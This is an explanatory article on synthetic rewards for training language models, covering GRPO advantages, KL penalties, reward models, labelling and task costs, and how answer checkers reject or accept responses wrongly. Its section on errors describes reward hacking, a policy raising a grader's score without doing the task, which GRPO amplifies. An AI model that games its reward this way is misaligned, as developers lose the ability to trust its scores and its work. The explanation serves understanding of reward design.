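# Synthetic rewards for training language models: how they are built, where they mislead and how far they scale

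## What a synthetic reward is and how it trains a model

A synthetic reward is a score that a program, a written rule or another model gives to a language model's output during training, so that a person doesn't have to judge each output. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from a program that compares the final answer to a maths problem with a stored solution, a test suite that runs generated code, or a second language model that marks an essay against a list of criteria.

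Most of the difficulty with synthetic rewards arises because, in this kind of training, the reward is the only information about quality that enters the update. If a wrong answer scores 1, the update treats it exactly as it treats a right answer that scores 1.

### The training loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one, so the same prompt gives different text on different tries. Reinforcement learning depends on that variation. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to one task. A response is one complete attempt, from a one-line answer to a long run of an agent with tools. A grader then scores each response. The grader can be a checker, which is an ordinary program, or a judge, which is a language model instructed to assess the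 response. An optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of the better-scoring responses slightly more probable and those of the worse-scoring ones slightly less. The updated policy writes responses to new tasks, and the loop repeats, often for thousands of steps.

The policy is not shown correct solutions during this stage, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate written examples. It can therefore arrive at methods that nobody demonstrated, but training can only strengthen what the policy already produces occasionally.

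Training can require scores faster than any team of human graders could produce them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run with 32 questions per step, 16 responses to each question and 10,400 steps. That makes about 5.3 million responses, and those from each step had to be scored before the next update.

### From scores to updates

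A raw score is a poor guide to what training should reinforce, because a score of 1 is much more informative on a task the policy nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves. Training methods therefore compare each score with a baseline, roughly what the policy usually gets on that task, and call the difference the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, estimates the baseline with a second network, the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and needs similar memory and computing time.

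*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and uses the other responses to the same task as the baseline. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls GRPO the workhorse for improving reasoning in language models, and recent work such as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) still trains with it. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is:

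A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Take eight responses to one maths problem, of which two are correct and score 1 while six are wrong and score 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. (This uses the standard deviation as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out, with the sum of squares divided by the full group size. Code that divides by G − 1 gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

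The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the total for the two correct responses is equal and opposite to the total for the six wrong ones. *COPO* (2025) notes that responses above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely, whatever the average is. The scale of the reward also has no effect, so a grader that gave 10 for a correct answer would produce the same +1.73. In the basic version, where the grader scores only the finished response, every token in a response receives the same advantage, including the tokens of a bad step in a solution that reached the right answer.

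If all eight responses score alike, every numerator is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing about the task. This holds for eight failures as much as for eight successes: *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* points out that the signal vanishes however many of the responses were wrong. *RePO* (2025) finds the problem most evident on tasks that are too easy or too hard for the current policy, and when the policy's responses have become too similar to one another. A useful task for GRPO is one that the policy sometimes solves, and a useful grader is one whose scores differ within a group. (The division by the standard deviation also changes how much weight easy and hard tasks carry, which is a bias of its own.)

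The optimiser limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. For each token, it divides the token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the version that generated the response. The token stops contributing to the update once this ratio rises above a set range around 1 when the advantage is positive, or falls below that range when the advantage is negative. GRPO takes this method, called clipping, from PPO.

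### The penalty for drift

Clipping limits each update, but thousands of small updates can still carry the policy a long way from where it began. Many training runs therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way of expressing how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the quantity to maximise becomes:

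average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gave some token a probability of 0.3 and the policy now gives it 0.9. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at a token as q − log q − 1, where q is the starting model's probability divided by the policy's. Here q is one third and the estimate comes to 0.43; if the two models agreed, it would be 0. With the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty on that token is about 0.017. With the β of 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, it would be about 0.0004.

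The second figure is small, and DeepSeek weakened the constraint further by replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore kept the policy close to a recent version of itself but set no fixed limit on drift over the whole run. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* lists the KL penalty as an optional part of GRPO.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training a model after its initial pretraining, tested the KL penalty on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with values of β from 0.1 down to 0.001. Policies that drifted further from their starting model typically had lower average scores across the full set of evaluations, though in one comparison the run with the largest drift had the highest average. In the same experiments, a policy that started from a weaker model had to drift further to reach the same training reward as one that started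 from a stronger model. The penalty is imprecise because a policy drifts both when it learns the task and when it learns to fool the grader, and the penalty applies equally to both.

### Reward models trained on human comparisons

The penalty is older than GRPO and was originally meant to protect a different kind of reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used video games and simulated robots, where using a person's feedback directly as the reward would have been "prohibitively expensive". Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and a second model was trained to predict which clip a person would prefer and so supply the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the experiments with real human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

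This second model is a reward model. It gives each response a single number r, and training fits the numbers so that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is:

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If response A scores one point higher than response B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. If it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

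Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, producing InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Even after their training, two contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The reward model therefore predicted the preferences of a particular group of people who often disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues added a per-token KL penalty to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model.

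The human work continues after the first dataset. As the policy changes, it writes responses unlike any that the contractors compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. *DeepSeekMath* likewise notes that an old reward model may not be adequate for the current policy, and experiments with retraining the reward model on fresh samples.

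A reward model of this kind already meets half of the definition of a synthetic reward, since no person scores the individual response. Its standard for scoring still comes from tens of thousands of human comparisons. Newer kinds of reward replace some or all of those comparisons too.

### The kinds of synthetic reward

In December 2022, *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's comparisons under a short list of written principles. In November 2024, *Tulu 3* introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a verification function replaces the reward model. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* popularized RLVR, using answer checks and code tests as the reward for reasoning tasks. By the time Gupta and Joshi published their survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), most open reasoning models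 were trained with it.

The rewards now in use fall roughly into these kinds:

- An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a stored reference answer, by matching strings, by allowing a numerical tolerance or by symbolic algebra.
- An execution test runs the response. It feeds a generated program a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, or passes a formal proof to a proof system such as Lean.
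- A written rule states in ordinary language what a good response should do or avoid, and a judge applies the rule to a response or to a pair of them. The judge's verdicts can serve as the reward directly, or as training data for a reward model.
- A rubric splits quality into a list of criteria, often weighted and often specific to one task. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might give five points for advice to call an ambulance and another might take two away for naming a drug without a dose. The judge decides each criterion and the points add up to the reward.
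- A signal from the model itself needs no outside grader. The reward can be agreement with the majority of the policy's own answers, for example, or the probability that the policy assigns to a reference answer.

The term "verifiable reward" covers the first two kinds. It describes how an output is checked, but the check can still be wrong if a stored answer is incorrect or a test suite misses a bug. Further down the list, the score depends less on anything outside a language model, but the methods can be used on tasks where no one can write an answer key.

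### Errors in the reward, and reward hacking

All of these graders make mistakes. Four terms are enough to describe these mistakes, and a railway ticket gate can illustrate each one.

The true reward is the score the designer intended, as opposed to the score the grader gives. Similarly, a railway wants to admit passengers who have paid the right fare, but its ticket gate can only test whether a ticket scans as valid.

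A false positive is a bad response that the grader rewards, and a false negative is a good response that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of bad responses that the grader rewards, and the false-negative rate is the share of good responses that it rejects.

Whether a verdict is an error depends on the choice of true reward. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a model that reaches a correct answer through flawed steps. Rewarding that answer is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but not if the designer only wanted correct answers.

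Both errors directly affect the GRPO update. In the earlier group of eight, two responses were correct. If the grader also accepts one of the wrong responses, three responses score 1 and each gets an advantage of +1.29, including the wrong one. If the grader instead rejects one of the two correct responses, the remaining correct one gets +2.65. The rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong answers, so training makes a correct solution less likely.

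Reward hacking means raising the grader's score without doing what the score was meant to measure. At the station, adults start buying child tickets because they notice that these also open the gate. The gate records a valid ticket for every entry while fare income falls. The same can happen in training without any plan to deceive. The policy produces a response that the grader wrongly accepts, perhaps by chance. That response gets a positive advantage, so similar responses become more frequent and get positive advantages too. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

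## What synthetic rewards cost compared with human labels

Developers accept graders that make such errors largely because they cost less than human labels. At a dollar per response, paying people to grade the 5.3 million responses in the *DeepSeek-R1* run would have cost $5.3 million.

Each verdict is far cheaper with synthetic rewards, but verdicts are only part of the total cost. Synthetic rewards don't reduce the cost of generating responses, which takes the same computing time regardless of the grader. They tend to raise the cost of writing tasks, because someone has to build each task so that a program or a judge can grade it. A developer pays to write a task and its grader only once, however often training reuses the task. Tasks and graders also need upkeep, because policies improve until the tasks are too easy, and developers change their minds about what a good response is.

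### The price of one label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, priced a simple kind of label: which of two summaries of a Reddit post is better. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written. Their prompt averaged 830 tokens and the model's written reasoning 61. They ran each comparison twice with the summaries in swapped order, to cancel any preference for the first or second position:

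2 × (830 × $0.03 / 1,000 + 61 × $0.06 / 1,000) = $0.057

One estimate puts the cost of a label at about $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person, which makes the model more than ten times cheaper. The human figure assumes an average of 304 words to read, at the Google Cloud annotation service's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. The estimate excludes the cost of training annotators, the higher fees of experts and the work of setting up the model.

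The gap has widened since. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised in September 2026) puts a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and a model's label at under $0.01. *SeekJudge* (2026), a study of judges for computer-use agents, prices OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini at $0.25 per million tokens read and $2.00 per million written. At those rates, the same two calls for the Reddit label would cost about $0.0007, roughly a ninetieth of the 2023 price. This estimate is a little low because current judges often reason at length before they answer. If each call wrote 1,000 tokens instead of 61, the label would cost $0.0044.

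Cheap labels save money only if they train an equally good policy. In tests by Lee and colleagues, reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences better than those trained on AI labels, with accuracies of 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries and 76.0% against 67.8% for helpful dialogue. The held-out preferences came from the same source as the human training labels, which favours the reward models trained on human labels. Yet the finished policies were about equally good. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained with human labels to the starting model's summaries 73% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with AI labels.

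*HRLAIF* (2024) reports that labelling nine responses to a prompt cost ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5 and about ¥150 with human annotators. But label accuracy on one kind of task doesn't necessarily carry over to another, and on maths prompts GPT-3.5's labels were correct only 55.55% of the time. A procedure with several stages raised accuracy on maths to 80% and added only ¥0.03 to the average cost, bringing it to ¥0.35.

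### Grading 160,000 responses

Scoring 16 responses to each of 10,000 tasks once requires 160,000 verdicts. If a checker takes one second per verdict on one processor core, and a core costs $0.05 an hour, the full pass takes 44 core-hours and costs about $2. If the checker runs a one-minute test suite for each response, the pass costs about $133.

If a judge reads 2,000 tokens (instructions, task and response) and writes 500 for each verdict, a verdict would cost $0.0015 with GPT-5-mini. For a small open model on the developer's own hardware, *SeekJudge* uses rates of $0.04 per million tokens read and $0.20 per million written, which would lower the cost to $0.00018.

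Long agent runs cost more to judge. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,019 recordings of agents operating computers and phones, some of them 100 steps long with a screenshot at each step. Judging one of those long runs with GPT-5-mini would cost $0.027 if the model read 100,000 tokens and wrote 1,000.

| Grader | Price per verdict | 160,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Program, one second of processor time (assumed price) | $0.00001 | $2 |
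| Small open judge, short response (*SeekJudge*, July 2026) | $0.00018 | $29 |
| GPT-5-mini, short response (*SeekJudge*, July 2026) | $0.0015 | $240 |
| GPT-5-mini, long agent run of assumed length (*SeekJudge*, July 2026) | $0.027 | $4,300 |
| Person, one preference label (Lambert, September 2026) | $1 or more | $160,000 or more |

The figure in the last row is too low for agent runs, which take people much longer to assess than a pair of short answers. Sun and colleagues needed about 800 hours of human work to label their recordings, or 47 minutes for each one they kept. Three annotators read every run, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. At that rate, 160,000 runs would take one person more than 60 years of full-time work.

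The affordable judges in the *OSReward* tests were also less reliable. On the 284 hardest recordings, even the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52% of the time, mostly because the judges accepted runs that had failed. Sun and colleagues consider the few judges they would trust too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training requires, and they trained smaller judges that cost 30 to 60 times less.

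A developer who hosts the judge pays for the hardware that runs it. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), training took 8.8 hours on four graphics processors (GPUs) without a judge and 11.7 hours on five with one. The paper reports this as a 33% increase in wall-clock time, but GPU-hours, which the developer pays for, rose 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5. The experiments in *RLAR* (2026) used eight H100 GPUs for training and a separate cluster of eight older A100s to run the reward models. When the policy is small, a judge that costs a fraction of a cent per verdict can still take a large share of the budget.

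### Paying people for some of the labels

People and models make different mistakes, which is a reason to buy labels from both. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. A larger dataset averages out noise but not bias. If a model judge favours long answers, buying more of its labels won't correct that, however low the price.

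Lee and colleagues found no benefit from simply pooling human and AI labels to train a reward model. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% when they used human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant.

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method from the Allen Institute for AI for choosing which comparisons to send to people. Miranda's team collected both human and GPT-4 labels for MultiPref, a set of more than 10,000 comparisons. They built mixtures that used human labels for different items, trained a reward model on each mixture and scored it on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. They then fitted a regression to predict the score from counts of the kinds of items that people labelled, such as items with long prompts or two similar responses. This let them compare new mixtures without training on them.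 A mixture with about 37% human labels outperformed the fully human version of MultiPref, and the team found similar patterns on other preference datasets.

Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had a moderately complex intent. Miranda suggests this is because models can handle the simple prompts, while the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for models.

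If a human label costs $1 and a model label costs $0.01, labelling 10,000 comparisons this way would cost about $3,760, compared with $10,000 for human labels alone. The saving isn't immediate, because the predictor first needs a dataset with both kinds of label. The evidence also covers only the reward model, not the policy trained with it. Lee and colleagues found that clear differences in reward-model accuracy disappeared in the finished policy, so a gain on RewardBench may also disappear after training.

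### The price of a task

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research group Epoch AI and published their findings by February 2026. Some worked at frontier labs or newer AI labs, and others at start-ups that sell training environments. An environment is the setting in which an agent acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a web application. A task consists of a goal within an environment and a grader.

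Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. In rare cases, an especially complex software task can cost $20,000. Environments cost extra. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel (2026) in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. If a $300,000 copy is used for 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Deals with exclusive rights cost four to five times as much.

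The 10,000 tasks in the example above would therefore cost $2 million to $20 million before anyone graded a response. Compared with that, neither the $240 for a judge nor the $4,300 matters much.

Much of the money is spent on quality. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, "but managing them and doing quality control is hard." Buyers have to make sure that contractors aren't just pasting in a language model's work. The first version of a grader usually has loopholes, and closing them takes many rounds of testing. One researcher complained that hastily generated copies of websites had so many bugs that they were useless.

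A task also has to suit the policy's current ability. Interviewees wanted the policy to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If it never succeeds, the task may be impossible. At a pass rate of around 70%, a developer might replace the task with a harder one.

Training at the low end of that range takes a lot of compute. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 16 responses contains at least one success only 28% of the time, and the other groups provide no training signal for GRPO. Using 64 responses raises this to 73%, but the policy has to generate four times as much text.

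### Whether cheap tasks waste compute

That cost of generating responses is the basis of an argument for paying more per task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated in August 2025 what a developer would soon spend on running one task:

500,000 tokens × 64 responses × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If each task is used five times across research and production runs, the total is $2,400. They argued that compute and data are complements, so it makes little sense to save money on a task and then spend $2,400 running it. They predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task. The three wrote for Mechanize, a company that builds and sells such tasks, and the essay ends by advertising jobs for engineers to build them.

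Every input to this estimate is uncertain. The 500,000 tokens per response were a projection. At the time, Erdil and colleagues put frontier tasks at about 100,000, which gives $96 per use and $480 over five uses. They attributed the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's report describes 16 responses per question. With 16 responses and the original 500,000 tokens, the cost falls to $120 per use and $600 over five.

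xAI charged customers $15 per million tokens for Grok 4's output. Sixty-four responses of 500,000 tokens each make 32 million tokens, so every dollar in the price per million adds $32 per use. Five uses would therefore cost $2,400 at Grok 4's price. At the $2.00 that GPT-5-mini cost in July 2026, one use would cost $64 and five would cost $320. GPT-5-mini is a small model and a flagship would cost more, but flagships are also getting cheaper to run. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A cut of that size would reduce the $2,400 to $1,440.

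List price may not be the right measure of cost. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026. At that margin, the compute for $2,400 of tokens costs about $360. Erdil and colleagues use the list price because a lab could have sold the same compute to customers. This is reasonable for a lab that is short of compute, as Anthropic says it has consistently been, but it overstates the cost for a lab with idle machines.

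The weaker step in the argument is the inference that, because compute and tasks are complements, spending on them should be similar. Even if a task costs $2,400 to run, whether it is worth spending thousands to make depends on how much each extra dollar improves it. If an automated pipeline can produce a sound task for very little, expensive compute is a reason to test that task carefully, but not necessarily to commission one by hand.

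Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a pipeline that builds coding tasks from GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes). It started with 450,000 of them. A language model wrote installation instructions for each one, and the pipeline then ran the project's tests. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the real fix, every such test passed afterwards, and the fix broke no test that had passed before. That left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the pull requests. Another pipeline, SWE-smith, avoids this low yield by planting bugs in working code and keeping those that break at least one test. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. Buying that many at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost about $5 million to $49 million.

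Developers can limit the compute wasted on generated tasks by screening them. If the policy always or never solves a task, a developer can tell after one or two groups of attempts, because all the attempts get the same score. A loophole in the grader is harder to spot because it can produce a mixture of high and low scores, just as a good task does. Quality control is therefore worth paying for, whether a person or a pipeline wrote the task.

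The pipelines depend on code that already comes with tests. No equivalent archive exists for office work such as filing an expense report or updating customer records, and Barber and Denain found demand for this kind of work growing fast. Hand-built tasks make the most sense there. Even so, the prices Barber and Denain heard were mostly below the few thousand dollars that the Mechanize essay had predicted about half a year earlier.

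### Upkeep

A synthetic reward is much cheaper to revise than a set of human labels. When a developer changes the standard for a good response, the old comparisons lose their value and people have to make new ones. At the rates in *HRLAIF*, relabelling InstructGPT's 33,000 or so prompts would cost roughly ¥5 million with people and ¥12,000 with a model. The developer should still check the model's new instructions against some human judgements, but a small number can be enough. OpenAI's rule-based rewards relied on 518 human-labelled completions.

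As the policy improves, the developer needs harder tasks, even if the environment's rules never change. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, published in November 2026, notes that environments lose value as models improve, which encourages vendors to sell them to as many customers as possible while they can. Serving a second customer costs the vendor almost nothing, which helps to explain the steep premium for exclusive rights.

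### Spending in 2026

Estimates of what labs spend on environments vary widely. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. In an undated analysis, *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the venture capital firm Wing put Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year. Wing expected that figure to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still leave it well short of $1 billion.

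Even the higher figure is small next to the compute bill. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, based on the share-sale prospectus the company filed that October. A billion dollars would be about 8% of that annual rate. The comparison is rough because this compute covers far more than reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final training runs made up only 10% to 23% of research and development compute at the three companies they examined. Much of the rest goes on experiments, which fits Erdil and colleagues' assumption that labs run each task several times.

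Spending on people is still rising. Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other professionals to evaluate models and produce training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, and roughly two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports these figures, citing The Information. In November, Mercor's chief executive said the company spends three times as much on running models as on employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

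American data companies also sell to Chinese labs, and ChinaTalk puts those sales at roughly half a billion dollars. That total covers data labelling in general, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) found no separate figure for environments. None of these totals separates payments to people for judging responses from payments for writing tasks and rubrics.

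## Checking answers against a reference

The cheapest grader in the price table above is a program, such as an answer checker. An answer checker ignores the reasoning in a response and returns 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if it isn't. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into extracting the answer, normalising its notation and testing it for equivalence. An error at any of these steps can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

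### One answer, step by step

Suppose the task is to find how many hours a pump needs to fill a tank. The reference answer is 0.5, and the policy correctly outputs 1/2.

The checker first has to extract the answer. A long response contains many numbers, including intermediate results and answers that the policy later abandons. Developers therefore often tell the policy to put its final answer inside the \boxed command of LaTeX (a markup language for mathematical notation), and the checker searches for that command. If the response ends "so the pump needs 1/2 an hour" without a box, the checker finds nothing and returns 0. Taking the last number instead can also fail, since the checker would extract 3 from a response ending "1/2, as we saw in step 3". Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

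Normalisation then removes differences that carry no meaning, such as extra spaces or two LaTeX commands for the same fraction. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found that even Math-Verify, a widely used checker from Hugging Face, accepts \frac{1}{2} when the reference is \frac{1}{2} but rejects the same answer followed by a full stop.

The equivalence test comes last. A string comparison fails to match "1/2" with "0.5" because the characters differ. A numerical comparison matches them by dividing 1 by 2 and checking that the result is within a small tolerance of 0.5. Symbolic algebra also matches them, by subtracting one expression from the other and simplifying the difference to zero, and it can handle answers with variables. Some checkers try the three methods in this order and stop at the first match.

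Suppose the policy writes "1/2 hour" in the box. If normalisation leaves the unit in place, the numerical comparison may fail because "hour" is not a number. If normalisation deletes the unit, the answer passes, but so would "1/2 minute". The answer "30 minutes" is correct but fails either way, unless the checker can convert units. A full sentence in the box causes even more trouble. When Xin put "The answer is" in front of correct answers, three checkers accepted 28%, 40% and 49% of them. Xin doesn't count these rejections as defects, since not every tool is meant to handle sentences, but in training the rejected answers would still score 0.

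### DeepSeek-R1's rewards

Because extracting an answer depends on its layout, developers often reward the layout as well. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first of the two models in *DeepSeek-R1*, with two rule-based rewards of equal weight. The accuracy reward was determined by checking the final answer or, for coding tasks, running test cases. The format reward was given when the policy put its reasoning between designated tags, which separated it from the answer.

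R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. If accuracy and format are worth one point each, a correct response with half its reasoning in the wrong language still outscores a wrong response entirely in the right language, by 2.5 to 2.

The language reward carries more weight when every response in a group is correct, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, however small. If eight correct responses are all in the right format, but seven are entirely in the target language and one is 90% in it, the scores are 3 and 2.9. The lower-scoring response gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer among eight would get if accuracy were the only reward. DeepSeek found that the language reward slightly reduced the model's performance,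 but kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* explains that DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies tend to hack them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline. For general requests, where there was no answer to check, DeepSeek did use reward models, trained on 66,000 comparisons by its own V3 model and 106,000 safety labels. It limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage because it found that using them for more steps may lead to reward hacking.

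### How often checkers reject correct answers

DeepSeek's choice makes sense in mathematics, where rule-based checkers seldom accept wrong answers. Their usual mistake is to reject correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three checkers on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's responses to problems from four mathematical training sets and one set that covers fields such as physics and finance. The study treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, and on a sample of 1,000 they agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

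Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. Recall is therefore one minus the false-negative rate. In mathematics all three checkers had a precision of at least 0.99, but their recall was lower:

| Checker | Recall in mathematics (mean of four datasets) | Recall in general science |
|---|---|---|
| Verl, mostly string matching | 0.86 | 0.35 |
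| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.47 |

In general science, two of the three rejected more than half of the correct responses.

A checker with a precision of 0.99 can still accept much more than 1% of wrong answers, because precision also depends on how many responses are correct. If 900 of 1,000 responses are correct and the checker accepts 810 of those, a precision of 0.99 means it also accepts about eight of the 100 wrong responses, a false-positive rate of about 8%. On a hard dataset, where most responses are wrong, the same precision would correspond to a false-positive rate well below 1%.

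Huang and colleagues also found that recall falls as the model that writes the responses gets stronger. They attribute this to stronger models solving problems whose answers are harder to compare. In one example, which asks for the number of points where a polygon's diagonals cross, the reference is "n choose 4" and the response is the equivalent n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. In another, the reference is π/4 and the response is 45°.

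In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) started instead with answers that a checker, Prime Verifier, had marked wrong. They generated four responses to each of about 250,000 problems and collected 226,000 that had a boxed answer and that the checker had rejected. Two language models re-examined each response, and both judged the answer correct in 87,000 cases (38.5%). The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on one.

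The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not of correct responses, so it isn't a false-negative rate. There were about a million responses in all. If the checker correctly accepted all the others, it rejected roughly 10% of the correct responses, which is in line with the recall figures in the table. The true rate would be higher if some of the others had no boxed answer or were wrong.

Differences in wording were the commonest cause of these rejections, followed by formatting and then by notation. Some pairs from their collection:

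| Reference answer | Rejected response | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Any odd number of participants | odd | Wording |
| 18.8° | 18.8 | Missing unit |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Interval or inequality |
| 1 ± √19 | 1 + √19, 1 − √19 | Combined or separate solutions |
| 600/7 | 85.71 | Exact or rounded |
| 1.27% | 1.3% | Rounding |

The last two rows are debatable. A teacher who wanted an exact answer would mark 85.71 wrong, and so might a developer. Part of the 38.5% therefore depends on how strict the true reward should be.

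Xin's audit avoids that problem by starting from 4,990 reference answers instead of collected responses. Xin rewrote the answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection is certainly an error. Across 307,420 verdicts, the four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. The Math-Verify library had the two lowest scores, 53.8% when set to extract plain expressions and 79.9% when set to extract LaTeX, which is the default. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. With the default setting, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, so a few lines of code to tidy the string would remove most of them.

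These percentages don't predict how many responses a training run would lose, because policies don't produce all the rewrites equally often. Xin also scored each configuration only on the kinds of notation it is supposed to handle, so the four percentages are based on somewhat different sets of rewrites.

The audit found one systematic false positive. A checker that compared numbers with a relative tolerance of 0.0001 rejected all off-by-one answers when the reference was below 10,000 but accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more, because an error of one is then at most 0.01% of the reference. The error rate averaged 16% over all the references, which hides the fact that the checker caught no off-by-one errors in counting problems with large answers. Requiring an exact match whenever the reference is a whole number would prevent these errors.

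### When the reference answer is wrong

A perfect equivalence test still gives the wrong reward if the reference answer is wrong. Every correct response then scores 0, and a response that gives the same wrong answer scores 1. Xu and colleagues came across three questions with incorrect reference answers during their review.

Gupta and Joshi collected higher figures from other work. One team studying the effect of wrong labels built a set of them from model answers that had been marked incorrect, but 16.4% of those answers were correct. Some of the reference answers were incomplete, and in other cases the equivalence check had failed. In a sample of tasks that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors. Even in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, 11% of the reference solutions were wrong.

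The checking software can also damage a good reference answer. It has to parse the reference as well as the response, and the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing the reference directly can alter the expression. One easy test is to submit each reference answer as if it were a response. About 94% of reference answers passed one such test, according to a Hugging Face figure cited by Xin.

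Neither that test nor most of the measurements above can reveal a reference answer that is wrong but parses well. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o to compare each answer with the reference and not to solve the problem, so a checker that enforced a wrong reference would have counted as accurate. Error rates measured against the correct answers are probably somewhat higher than the reported ones.

### The bias towards answers a checker can parse

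Checkers reject correct responses more often in particular notations, languages and kinds of answer, and training moves the policy away from those.

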